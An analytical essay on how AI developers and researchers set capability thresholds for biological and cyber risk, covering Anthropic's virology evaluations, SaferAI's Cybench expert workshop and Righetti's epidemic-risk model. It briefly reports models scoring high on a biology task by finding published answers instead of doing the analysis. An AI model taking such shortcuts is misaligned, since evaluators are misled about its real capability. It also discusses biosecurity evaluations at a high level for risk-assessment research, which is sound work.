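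Anthropic used a middle zone more explicitly for two long virology tasks, in which a model had to work through the design and laboratory stages of acquiring a virus. A score below 50% would rule out the ASL-3 threshold, a score above 80% would count as evidence that the model had crossed it, and a score in between would call for more tests. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither result ruled the threshold out. Anthropic described Sonnet 4 as "below our rule-in threshold", but a score below 80% is much weaker evidence of safety than a score below 50%. Anthropic nevertheless cleared the model based on its other results.

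Anthropic based other thresholds on how experts scored on the same tests, as OpenAI did. On one test of 33 questions about biological weapons, a model had to match or beat the experts on 27, or just over 80%. Both new models beat the experts on 17, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten them on 18. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded it by hand. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic set the threshold at the average expert's score, which was lower than the threshold OpenAI later chose.

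Outside partners were more directly involved in six computational biology tasks, which Anthropic used to check for a higher threshold, ASL-4. They helped choose a "lower bound" and an "upper bound" for each task. All the models were clearly below the lower bound on four tasks. On another, half the outputs from the two new models were above the lower bound, but some scored high because the models found published answers instead of doing the analysis. Anthropic doesn't say how the partners chose the bounds or how closely they agreed.

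Nobody knew what the passing score should be on a test of "creative biology". SecureBio, the organisation that wrote it, expected human experts to score about 10%, and Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%. Anthropic decided to treat a result "on par with" Sonnet 3.7 as weak evidence that a model was below ASL-4. Opus 4 scored 45% ± 8, and Sonnet 3.7's score was 41% ± 10. If those are 95% confidence intervals, the true score could have risen by up to about 15 points, so "on par" needed a margin that Anthropic had not set. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small gains hides the crossing of an important threshold, and did not rely on the test as strong evidence.

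### CB-1 and CB-2

In its 2026 documents, Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and neither definition contains a number. CB-1 covers known weapons and keeps most of the wording of the 2025 threshold. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need one of the few world-leading specialists.

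The wording of CB-2 is recent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers replacing specialists a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new wording excludes other routes to a weapon. He also expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He thinks they should honour their commitments even then, and should need very good evidence to relax a rule while a release is pending.

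Some of the numerical thresholds have changed too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports scores of 81% and 87% on the two virology tasks. Anthropic now calls a score above 80% "notable" and concludes that the model may have crossed CB-1. Another test checks whether a model can design working DNA that also gets past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. In 2025, a model reached the threshold if it could defeat several screening methods for a single pathogen. By September 2026, it had to succeed for all ten pathogens, with at least one method, to reach even "low concern". Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen, which might have been enough under the old wording. Anthropic says it gives the test little weight because the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work and fail some that would. It plans to drop the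 test.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies mostly on expert judgement. Specialists work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two chemists rated it 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and another rated it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

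A separate exercise gave contrary evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best team without a specialist beat one of those teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists using the model largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario.

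Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and was overconfident. It also made mistakes, some by a factor of ten or more, that only people with considerable expertise would catch. These are substantial reasons, since a team without a specialist might miss such a mistake and end up with a weapon that fails. But to rule out CB-2, a test would have to show that teams with the model still do worse than teams with a world-leading specialist by more than a stated margin. Five teams are too few to show that, and Anthropic has not stated a margin. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision, encourages the company to run larger human trials, develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

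Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but he wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He also doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in advance.

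### Safeguards before the threshold

Anthropic has meanwhile come to rely less on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, explains that the exact answer is "less consequential" once the safeguards for a threshold are in place. The company finds it hard to be fully confident whether its models have reached CB-1, so it treats them as if they had. Its risk reports then assess the danger that remains with the safeguards working, which it considers low but not negligible for known weapons.

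Anthropic has also added safeguards to a model it judged to be below CB-2. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, it called this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company released a version for general use, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the block is this broad because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. This policy reduces the harm done by a badly chosen margin, because a model just below the threshold gets much the same protection as one just above it. It also inconveniences biologists with harmless questions, who may reasonably ask what evidence would be enough to lift the restrictions.

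Safeguards must also be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported on a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which the company disclosed in its August risk report. Such a lapse matters more if a developer cares less about measuring capability because it trusts its safeguards.

One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them. The rationale is that showing a model has reached CB-2 currently requires evidence about the whole process of making a new weapon, which nobody can ethically carry out, while arguing that it hasn't requires finding only one step where the model still falls short. A warning level would depend on something measurable, such as how long a team takes to finish part of the process or how often a specialist has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance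 to a safeguard for each level and would have to justify not applying it.

Anthropic's middle zones were a step in this direction, though a result in one led only to more tests. The estimates for Mythos 5.2 would suit a warning level well. If experts had said beforehand that saving a team ten working days was enough to require a particular safeguard, the rise from 8.4 days to 15 would have triggered it. The experts would still have had to explain why they chose ten days rather than five or twenty. Also, saving 15 days on a plan that scores 3 out of 10 for feasibility may add very little risk.

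## The Cybench workshop: from benchmark tasks to attack probabilities

Anthropic did not publish the analysis behind its uplift limits, so outsiders cannot check how it got from a level of risk to a test score. In March 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to make a similar connection in public. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cyber security experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at one step of an attack if they had a model with a given score on a hacking test. They published the experts' individual estimates, which readers can use to work out the margin each group of experts would support.

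### Five puzzles and a baseline

Cybench is a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In these puzzles, contestants look for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately flawed program. Each puzzle has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. A model that solves a puzzle with a long first solve time can usually solve those with shorter times too, so the times provide a rough scale of difficulty.

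Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with first solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. Only four puzzles in the benchmark had taken longer than 330 minutes. The experts considered a criminal gang attacking a very large American company, and whether it would succeed in creating and deploying malicious software if the earlier steps had gone well. The organisers gave them a baseline probability of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had estimated for a gang without AI. For each puzzle, the experts then estimated the probability for a gang with full access to a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

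The online workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it in their group, and two and a half minutes revising their estimates. This was a compressed version of the IDEA protocol, and the experts gave single figures instead of ranges.

SaferAI invited twenty people and eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. Seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two of them because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misinterpreted the question. That left five complete sets of answers and two partial ones.

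### What the experts answered

The table shows each expert's first and final estimates, in per cent. The columns give the puzzles' first solve times, and the letters show which of two discussion groups each expert was in.

| Expert | 7 min | 42 min | 123 min | 244 min | 330 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 → 28 | 55 → 45 | 40 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 65 → 70 |
| A2 | 28 → 29 | 40 → 41 | | | |
| A3 | 35 → 28 | 35 → 35 | 30 → 32 | 40 → 55 | 70 → 70 |
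| A4 | 27 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 60 | 75 → 75 |
| B1 | 25 → 25.5 | 27 → 27 | 30 → 30 | 35 → 33 | 37 → 38 |
| B2 | 75 → 30 | 25.1 → 28 | | | |
| B3 | 25.5 → 25.5 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 33 | 38 → 38 |
| Group A, final average | 28.3 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| Group B, final average | 27.0 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 |

Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could reliably solve most puzzles with first solve times of up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues concluded that such models would raise the gang's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

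Discussion seems to have corrected at least one mistake. B2 first estimated 75% for the easiest puzzle, lowered this to 30%, and then started at 25.1% for a harder one. The 75% was probably a misreading.

Discussion also brought the members of each group closer together, but it did not bring the two groups closer to each other. On the 244-minute puzzle, A3 moved from 40% to 55% after seeing that the other two members of group A had answered 55% and 60%. B1 and B3 finished with identical answers on each of the last three puzzles. The gap between the group averages on the 244-minute puzzle grew from 18 points before the discussion to 25 points after it. B1 wrote that the discussion had been a reason to think more about whether a puzzle was "representative of a real network environment" and less about whether it was hard. That argument might have changed someone's answer in group A too, but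 the groups held their discussions separately.

There were too few people to tell whether the discussions caused the split or the groups happened to contain different kinds of expert. The groups already differed slightly before any discussion of the easiest puzzle, when group A's estimates ranged from 27% to 35% and two of the three in group B were 25% and 25.5%.

The design may have affected the answers in other ways. Everyone saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some participants felt that this pushed them to raise their estimate each time. The baseline could have had the opposite effect, keeping estimates close to it. An answer of 25.1% suggests that an expert started from the organisers' figure and adjusted it only slightly.

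### The inference gap

Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. It also thought the hardest puzzles came close to the conditions of real attacks. Group B replied, in effect, that a real operation involves many connected problems and is messier than a single, self-contained puzzle. It added that few people know how to use a language model well.

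Murray and colleagues call the problem the "inference gap", the gap between a test result and what experts infer from it about the real world. Both groups had the same information about what the model could do, and more puzzles of the same kind would not have resolved their disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, combinations of tests with different weaknesses, and research into why experts disagree about a test's validity. Uplift studies would narrow the gap but not close it. Anthropic's planning trial, for example, directly measured how much a model helped people, but it did not show how a better written plan translates into a successful attack.

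Some of the disagreement may have come from ambiguity in the question. The experts asked what defences the company had, how skilled the gang was at using language models and how long the gang had to complete the step. It was also unclear whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several.

Others doubted that first solve times measured difficulty. A puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious or requires obscure knowledge. A1 gave a lower estimate for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one, explaining that the longer puzzle took less creativity. But a model whose hardest puzzle takes 123 minutes should also be able to solve the 42-minute one, so the estimate should not have fallen. SaferAI's later studies define the level more carefully. A model at that level solves the named task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails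 at harder ones.

Murray and colleagues suggest treating group B's estimates as a "conservative lower bound" on the help a model gives. "Conservative" here means not exaggerating that help. A regulator who wanted to be cautious about the danger would start from group A's estimates.

### Reading a margin off the curve

Suppose a government will accept a rise of at most 10 percentage points in the gang's chance of success, from 25% to 35%. The margin is then the level of difficulty at which the experts' estimates reach 35%. Group A's average passes 35% between the 7-minute and 42-minute puzzles. A straight line between those two averages gives

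7 + (35 − 28.25)/(41.5 − 28.25) × (42 − 7) ≈ 25 minutes

Group B's average gets there only between the last two puzzles:

244 + (35 − 33)/(38 − 33) × (330 − 244) ≈ 278 minutes

The two margins differ by a factor of 11. SaferAI later ranked 42 Cybench puzzles by first solve time (40 from the original paper and two from its online repository). In that ranking, group A's limit comes before the 17th puzzle and group B's after the 36th. Group A's answers would require action before a model could solve 40% of the puzzles, and group B's only once it could solve more than 85%. The models of early 2025 were past group A's margin but far short of group B's.

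Averaging everyone's answers gives a margin of about 39 minutes, but this figure is sensitive to the rise the government accepts. The average is 35.6% for the 42-minute puzzle and 35.4% for the 123-minute one, so the curve is almost flat between them. If the government accepted a rise of 11 percentage points instead of 10, the margin would increase to about 129 minutes.

The acceptable rise in this example is invented, because nobody has agreed on one. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, mentions a 10% increase in cybercrime as a possible threshold but says the right threshold is unclear. A 10% increase is a much stricter limit than 10 percentage points, because if everything else about the attacks stayed the same, it would allow the gang's chance of success to rise only from 25% to 27.5%. Group A's average is above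 27.5% even for the easiest puzzle, and group B's reaches it by the 42-minute puzzle.

Testers also have to turn a model's score into a level of difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran. The model solved about 99% of those with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the rest. Its level is around 21 minutes if only reliable success counts, which is just inside group A's margin, but 45 minutes if its overall score is matched to the ranking, which is well outside that margin.

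Those results date from late 2025, and the benchmark is almost certainly too easy for the best models now. The attacks that OpenAI's Astra carried out on real software were much harder than a competition puzzle. For a model that can solve the 330-minute puzzle, group A's estimates imply a rise of 47 points and group B's a rise of 13. Both exceed the limit of 10, so the two groups' estimates would now support the same decision, though they would still support different decisions if the limit were 20. Cybench can no longer measure how much better the next model is, so setting a margin for that model would require a harder test and new expert estimates.

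### Six steps from a benchmark to a sum of money

A gang also has to get into the company beforehand and profit from the attack afterwards. In December 2025 SaferAI extended its approach to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
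3. Estimate these parameters for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, usually benchmarks, and assign one to each parameter.
5. Ask experts what value each parameter would take at about five levels of its indicator.
6. Combine the estimates and their ranges by simulation to get a distribution for the yearly damage.

Suppose 200 gangs each make five attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of those four numbers by a tenth, the damage rises by 46%, to about $29 million.

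A margin for a single stage can mislead. A rise from 25% to 35% makes one stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If the model helps by the same proportion at two other stages, the whole attack becomes 2.7 times as likely to succeed, even though no stage has exceeded its own limit. A limit on total damage would account for this combined increase.

SaferAI checked the third step by altering three of the twelve baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a specialist for review. He objected to all three altered ones. This was a good test of whether he was paying attention, but it could not show that the other nine were right.

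For the fourth step, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a collection of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Some of the parameters have little to do with either benchmark. For example, the experts struggled to say whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom, and they disagreed more about that stage than about most others.

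### Nine models, one with human experts

The attackers in the nine risk models include amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices, ransomware gangs, saboteurs of power networks and state spies. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates (ten parameters at five levels), with ranges and reasons, before and after a discussion led by experienced forecasters.

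The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot go above 100%, while a guess about how many new gangs will appear has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some experts thought the main barrier to becoming a ransomware criminal was getting accepted by an established group, which technical help would not change. Others expected newcomers to manage without joining one.

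A few answers were hard to make sense of. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for one parameter at every difficulty level. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Those whose answers are far from everyone else's ought to give wider ranges, and some did so consistently, while others hardly did.

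Having only five levels also caused a practical problem. Murray and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly the 45-minute level on Cybench, but the nearest easier puzzle the human experts had considered was an 11-minute one, so they used the estimates for that puzzle. On group A's curve from the March workshop, the values at 11 and 45 minutes differ by nearly 12 points, which is more than the margin in the example above.

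### Language models as stand-ins for experts

One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five security specialists, and a human specialist checked its estimates for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. An earlier SaferAI test had a similar result, with the language model agreeing closely with the more sceptical of two groups of experts.

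A margin based on the language model's estimates would therefore be laxer than one based on the human experts'. Nobody knows which estimates are more accurate, but the difference is too large to ignore.

The language model also estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the expected damage in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. Its explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues found another cause. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very high damage, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the expected damage even if AI changes nothing.

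Lorenz and Fritz (2026) got more encouraging results in *Scalable Delphi*, where they repeated both the March workshop and the ransomware study with panels of language models. (Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.) The panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities. Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguity about what the experts were supposed to take as given. When they asked the question again with clearer instructions, they got consistent estimates.

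They also checked the panels against known answers by having them predict an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark from the scores of other systems. The two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were typically wrong by about 5 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other systems' scores. But the panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score is also a different task from predicting what criminals will do with the model, which is what the human experts disagreed about.

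For now, language models may be most useful for testing the questions. Two of the seven people who finished the March workshop had misunderstood what they were being asked. A trial run with a language model costs very little and might have exposed the ambiguity before the workshop.

### Narrow questions or broad ones

SaferAI asks experts many narrow questions and uses their answers to calculate the total damage. An organiser could instead describe a new model in detail and ask the experts directly how much damage it would cause in a year.

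Narrow questions are easier to think about, and experts are more likely to interpret them the same way. The answers also show where the risk comes from, so defenders know at which stage to strengthen their defenses. If two experts disagree about the total risk, they can look for the parameter they disagree on.

However, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed list of stages will miss some routes that an expert would allow for when judging the overall outcome. If experts imagine different ways of completing each stage, their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Small errors also compound. If an expert's estimates for ten parameters are all 10% too high, their product is 2.6 times what it should be. Independent errors of that size would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by about a third. But experts who are too optimistic or pessimistic about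 AI in one answer are likely to be so in the others.

A more serious problem is that the parameters affect each other. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if companies lose more money, they will spend more on security. In SaferAI's models, the number of attackers doesn't depend on their success, and defences stay the same. The first simplification probably makes the estimated damage too low, and the second probably makes it too high. An expert answering a broad question can take both effects into account, although other people may find it hard to see how.

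Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. Nine experts might accept every parameter and still find the total absurd, because they disagree with the structure the organisers chose to connect the parameters. No question would have let them say so.

It is sensible to ask experts both the narrow questions and a broad one about total harm. After 50 narrow estimates, one more question adds little work, though it would be better to ask it first so that the arithmetic does not influence the answer. If the experts expect $50 million of damage and the model's estimate is $500 million, one of the figures is badly wrong, and looking for the reason would probably teach the organisers more than another round of either kind of question. A government's limit applies to total harm, so it should be compared with the broad answer. The narrow answers are more useful for deciding which test to watch.

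Researchers could also check some narrow estimates against events. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks once AI has mastered BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. It would be hard to prove that AI caused such a rise, because AI models and criminal habits are changing at the same time. But if no rise appeared, that would be good evidence that the experts' curve was too steep.

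## Two estimates of what a test result adds to epidemic risk

Two studies from 2025 estimate how much a test result adds to the yearly risk that somebody causes an epidemic. In the first, dozens of people estimated the increase directly. The second calculated it from six smaller estimates.

### A survey of conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the participants estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated the same risk assuming that AI had achieved a particular result by early 2026. The institute asked about thirteen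 of these results.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

Some of the other results raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers resembled the experts'.

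A conditional forecast translates a test result into an estimate of risk, which a government can set a limit on. The median expert thought that a model matching the virologists would come with an extra 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk. If a government accepted at most 0.1 points, its margin would have to lie well below that result. To locate the margin, an organiser must ask experts about several scores on the same test, as SaferAI did with its five puzzles. The institute took a step in this direction by asking about influenza twice, once with AI enabling 10% of non-experts and once with 50%.

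The margin also depends on safeguards. The last row of the table covers a case where developers keep model weights private and protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and major economies require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. The added risk falls from 0.95 points to 0.1, which moves the same ability from far outside the government's limit to just within it. But developers cannot make DNA screening compulsory, so they should not rely on a margin that assumes it until the law requires it.

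The test result is from early 2026, but the forecast is for an epidemic in 2028, and developers will release better models in between. An expert who expects this will include the later models in her forecast, so a regulator who attributes all 1.2 points to the first model to match the virologists is probably overstating what that model adds.

The institute's charts show 95% confidence intervals for the median, which indicate how precisely a panel of this size locates the middle opinion, not how much the experts disagree. The second study, by Luca Righetti, draws partly on the same survey and shows that they disagreed widely on narrower questions. Their estimates of how likely a person with a given education is to succeed in the laboratory ranged over several orders of magnitude. Their answers on whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic fell into two clusters, so the median could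 be a figure that hardly any of them believed. Some participants also misread that question, citing COVID-19 as proof even though a strain from a past pandemic would not necessarily cause a new one.

### A result that came years early

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of which include images. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped to develop it, and the experts who took it answered only questions from their own specialities. Even so, they averaged 22.1%, which xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also uses as its human baseline. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than about 95% of the experts.

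*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent in the survey thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, which had helped write the test, and found that o3 had already matched the best of five teams by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen results, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. Scores have kept rising. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the successor model.

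The early result did not prove the conditional forecast wrong, since that forecast was about what would follow from the result and not when it would arrive. But it did make the 0.3% baseline out of date. An expert's overall forecast should equal

p × (risk if the result occurs) + (1 − p) × (risk if it does not)

where p is her probability of the result. If she says 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the result, p can be at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. At a p of 10%, her risk without the result would be about 0.17%. Once she learns that the result has occurred, p becomes 1 and her forecast should rise to 1.5%. A government that had planned to tighten its rules when models matched virologists, and expected to have until 2030, would have had a few months.

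She might instead conclude that the test is easier than she thought, or that doing well on it takes less laboratory skill. This could be right. xAI cautions that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". But an expert who finds a test weak only after a model has passed it is changing her standard in response to the result, much as the CHART committee did with its required survival benefit. The organiser can make this less likely by asking in advance what she would conclude if the result came within six months. If her answer is "that the test was too easy", her 1.5% applies only to a slow arrival, and a margin based on it would be useless for the fast arrival that actually happened.

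### Six parameters

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) started from a stated gain in ability and calculated the resulting risk. He considered one kind of attack, in which up to five people, not under orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

His main scenario assumes two test results. The first is that, in a three-month randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or mathematics who can make an influenza virus. The second is that such graduates, using AI, write attack plans that a panel chosen by the US national security community rates 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

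The model multiplies six parameters. The first four differ between groups of people, and an arrow shows where the scenario changes an estimate:

| Parameter | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
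| Attempts per million able people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| *Yearly chance of a release* | *0.59% → 1.17%* | *0.16% → 3.43%* | *0.03% → 1.04%* |

The chance of a release is the product of the four rows above it, and its total across the groups rises from about 0.8% a year to 5.6%. Righetti put the fifth parameter, the probability that a released virus causes an epidemic, at 20%, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.1%. His own totals, from 100,000 simulations that draw each parameter from a range, are almost the same, at 0.15% and 1.05%.

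The sixth parameter is the number of deaths in such an epidemic. Righetti based it on natural epidemics, and it averages about 2.5 million. His estimate of yearly deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000. He calls these "expected deaths", but the 2,000 is the median of the simulations. A few simulated epidemics are extremely deadly, so the mean is higher, perhaps four times as high if the results are roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale). A government that wants to limit average harm should use the mean.

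According to AI Frontiers, giving hundreds of millions of people a virologist's skills would raise the probability of an attack "by orders of magnitude". Righetti's model shows why the increase could be smaller. In this model, the number of people capable of an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the people added belong to groups he considers less likely to attempt one.

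### Where the estimates came from

Righetti had good data on the number of graduates and the severity of epidemics, but little on the parameters in between. He relied partly on the survey for laboratory success. Its median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Most people would give up long before a year. Righetti estimated that about half of those still trying drop out each time the length of the effort doubles, based on terrorist plots, survey answers and studies of dieting and gym membership. Combining the success and dropout estimates gives an overall success rate of about 1%, with 85% of the successes going to people who persist for at least six months. To raise that rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit before six months, which is why a three-month trial is informative.

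The rate of attempts was the hardest to estimate. Righetti found roughly two cases in 30 years in which science graduates might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which implies about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. If such attempts are as common as known attempts to kill a US president, the rate is nearer 0.1. He chose 0.03 for graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Survey answers went as high as 100 per million, but he thought some of them unreasonable and gave them less weight.

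The trial in the scenario would measure only one of the changes in the table, the graduates' rise from 1% to 11%. If nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.47%, a third of the full increase. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that easier attacks would tempt more people. These assumptions are plausible, but the trial could not confirm them.

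The planning result, by contrast, has no visible effect on the numbers. Righetti assumed that AI would help people avoid detection, but that those who needed its help in the laboratory would be worse planners to begin with, and that the two effects would roughly cancel out. The model therefore can't be used to set a margin for the planning test.

A second scenario adds a model that can design a more dangerous virus. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but yearly deaths reach 52,000. This extra ability would therefore matter much more under a limit on deaths than under a limit on the probability of an epidemic.

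### The reviewers' lower figures

Six biosecurity specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, gave their own range for every parameter, saw the result the model calculated from those ranges, and could then override it. After reading each other's answers, they could revise their own.

| Median estimate (90% range) | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
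| Yearly risk without the AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4) | 0.1% (0.01–1) |
| Yearly risk with it | 1.0% (0.15–13) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3) |
| Yearly deaths without it | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Yearly deaths with it | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti considers the two sets of figures similar, and they are, relative to the width of the ranges. But a margin depends on the size of the increase, and the reviewers' estimated increase is about half of his. Taken alone, the six specialists expected deaths to rise only from 5,000 to 7,000. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviewers had seen his numbers before giving theirs, and some individual ranges still did not overlap.

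The difference between the estimates affects one of Righetti's main conclusions. He multiplied his 12,000 additional deaths a year by $8.75 million, a US government value for a life, to get about $100 billion a year, and concluded that such an AI model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The specialists' 2,000 additional deaths give $17.5 billion a year. But the definition concerns single events, not yearly averages, and any epidemic in Righetti's calculation meets it, however improbable.

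### Solving the model backwards

A decision-maker can start from a tolerable risk and work back to a gain in ability. Suppose a government accepts an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly risk of an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario, a gain of 10 points among graduates adds about 1 point of risk. If the relationship is a straight line, the margin is

10 × 0.1/1 = 1 point

so a developer would have to show that its model enables fewer than one extra graduate in a hundred to make the virus. With the reviewers' median increase of 0.5 points, the margin would be 2 points. If AI helped only the graduates and tempted nobody, it would be about 3.

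The margin is as uncertain as the risk it depends on. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.1 to 10 points for the added risk, which puts the margin at 10 points at the bottom of the range and 0.1 at the top. If 1% of graduates succeed unaided and the model truly adds nothing, the sample-size formula for a rule-out test gives about 1,200 people in each group for a margin of 1 point and more than 120,000 for a margin of 0.1 points. Each person would spend up to three months in a laboratory.

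A government that limits average risk would set the margin at about 0.4 points instead of using the midpoint, because a lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of about 2.7 points. The possibility that the experts have greatly underestimated the danger raises the average more than the possibility that they have overestimated it by the same factor lowers it.

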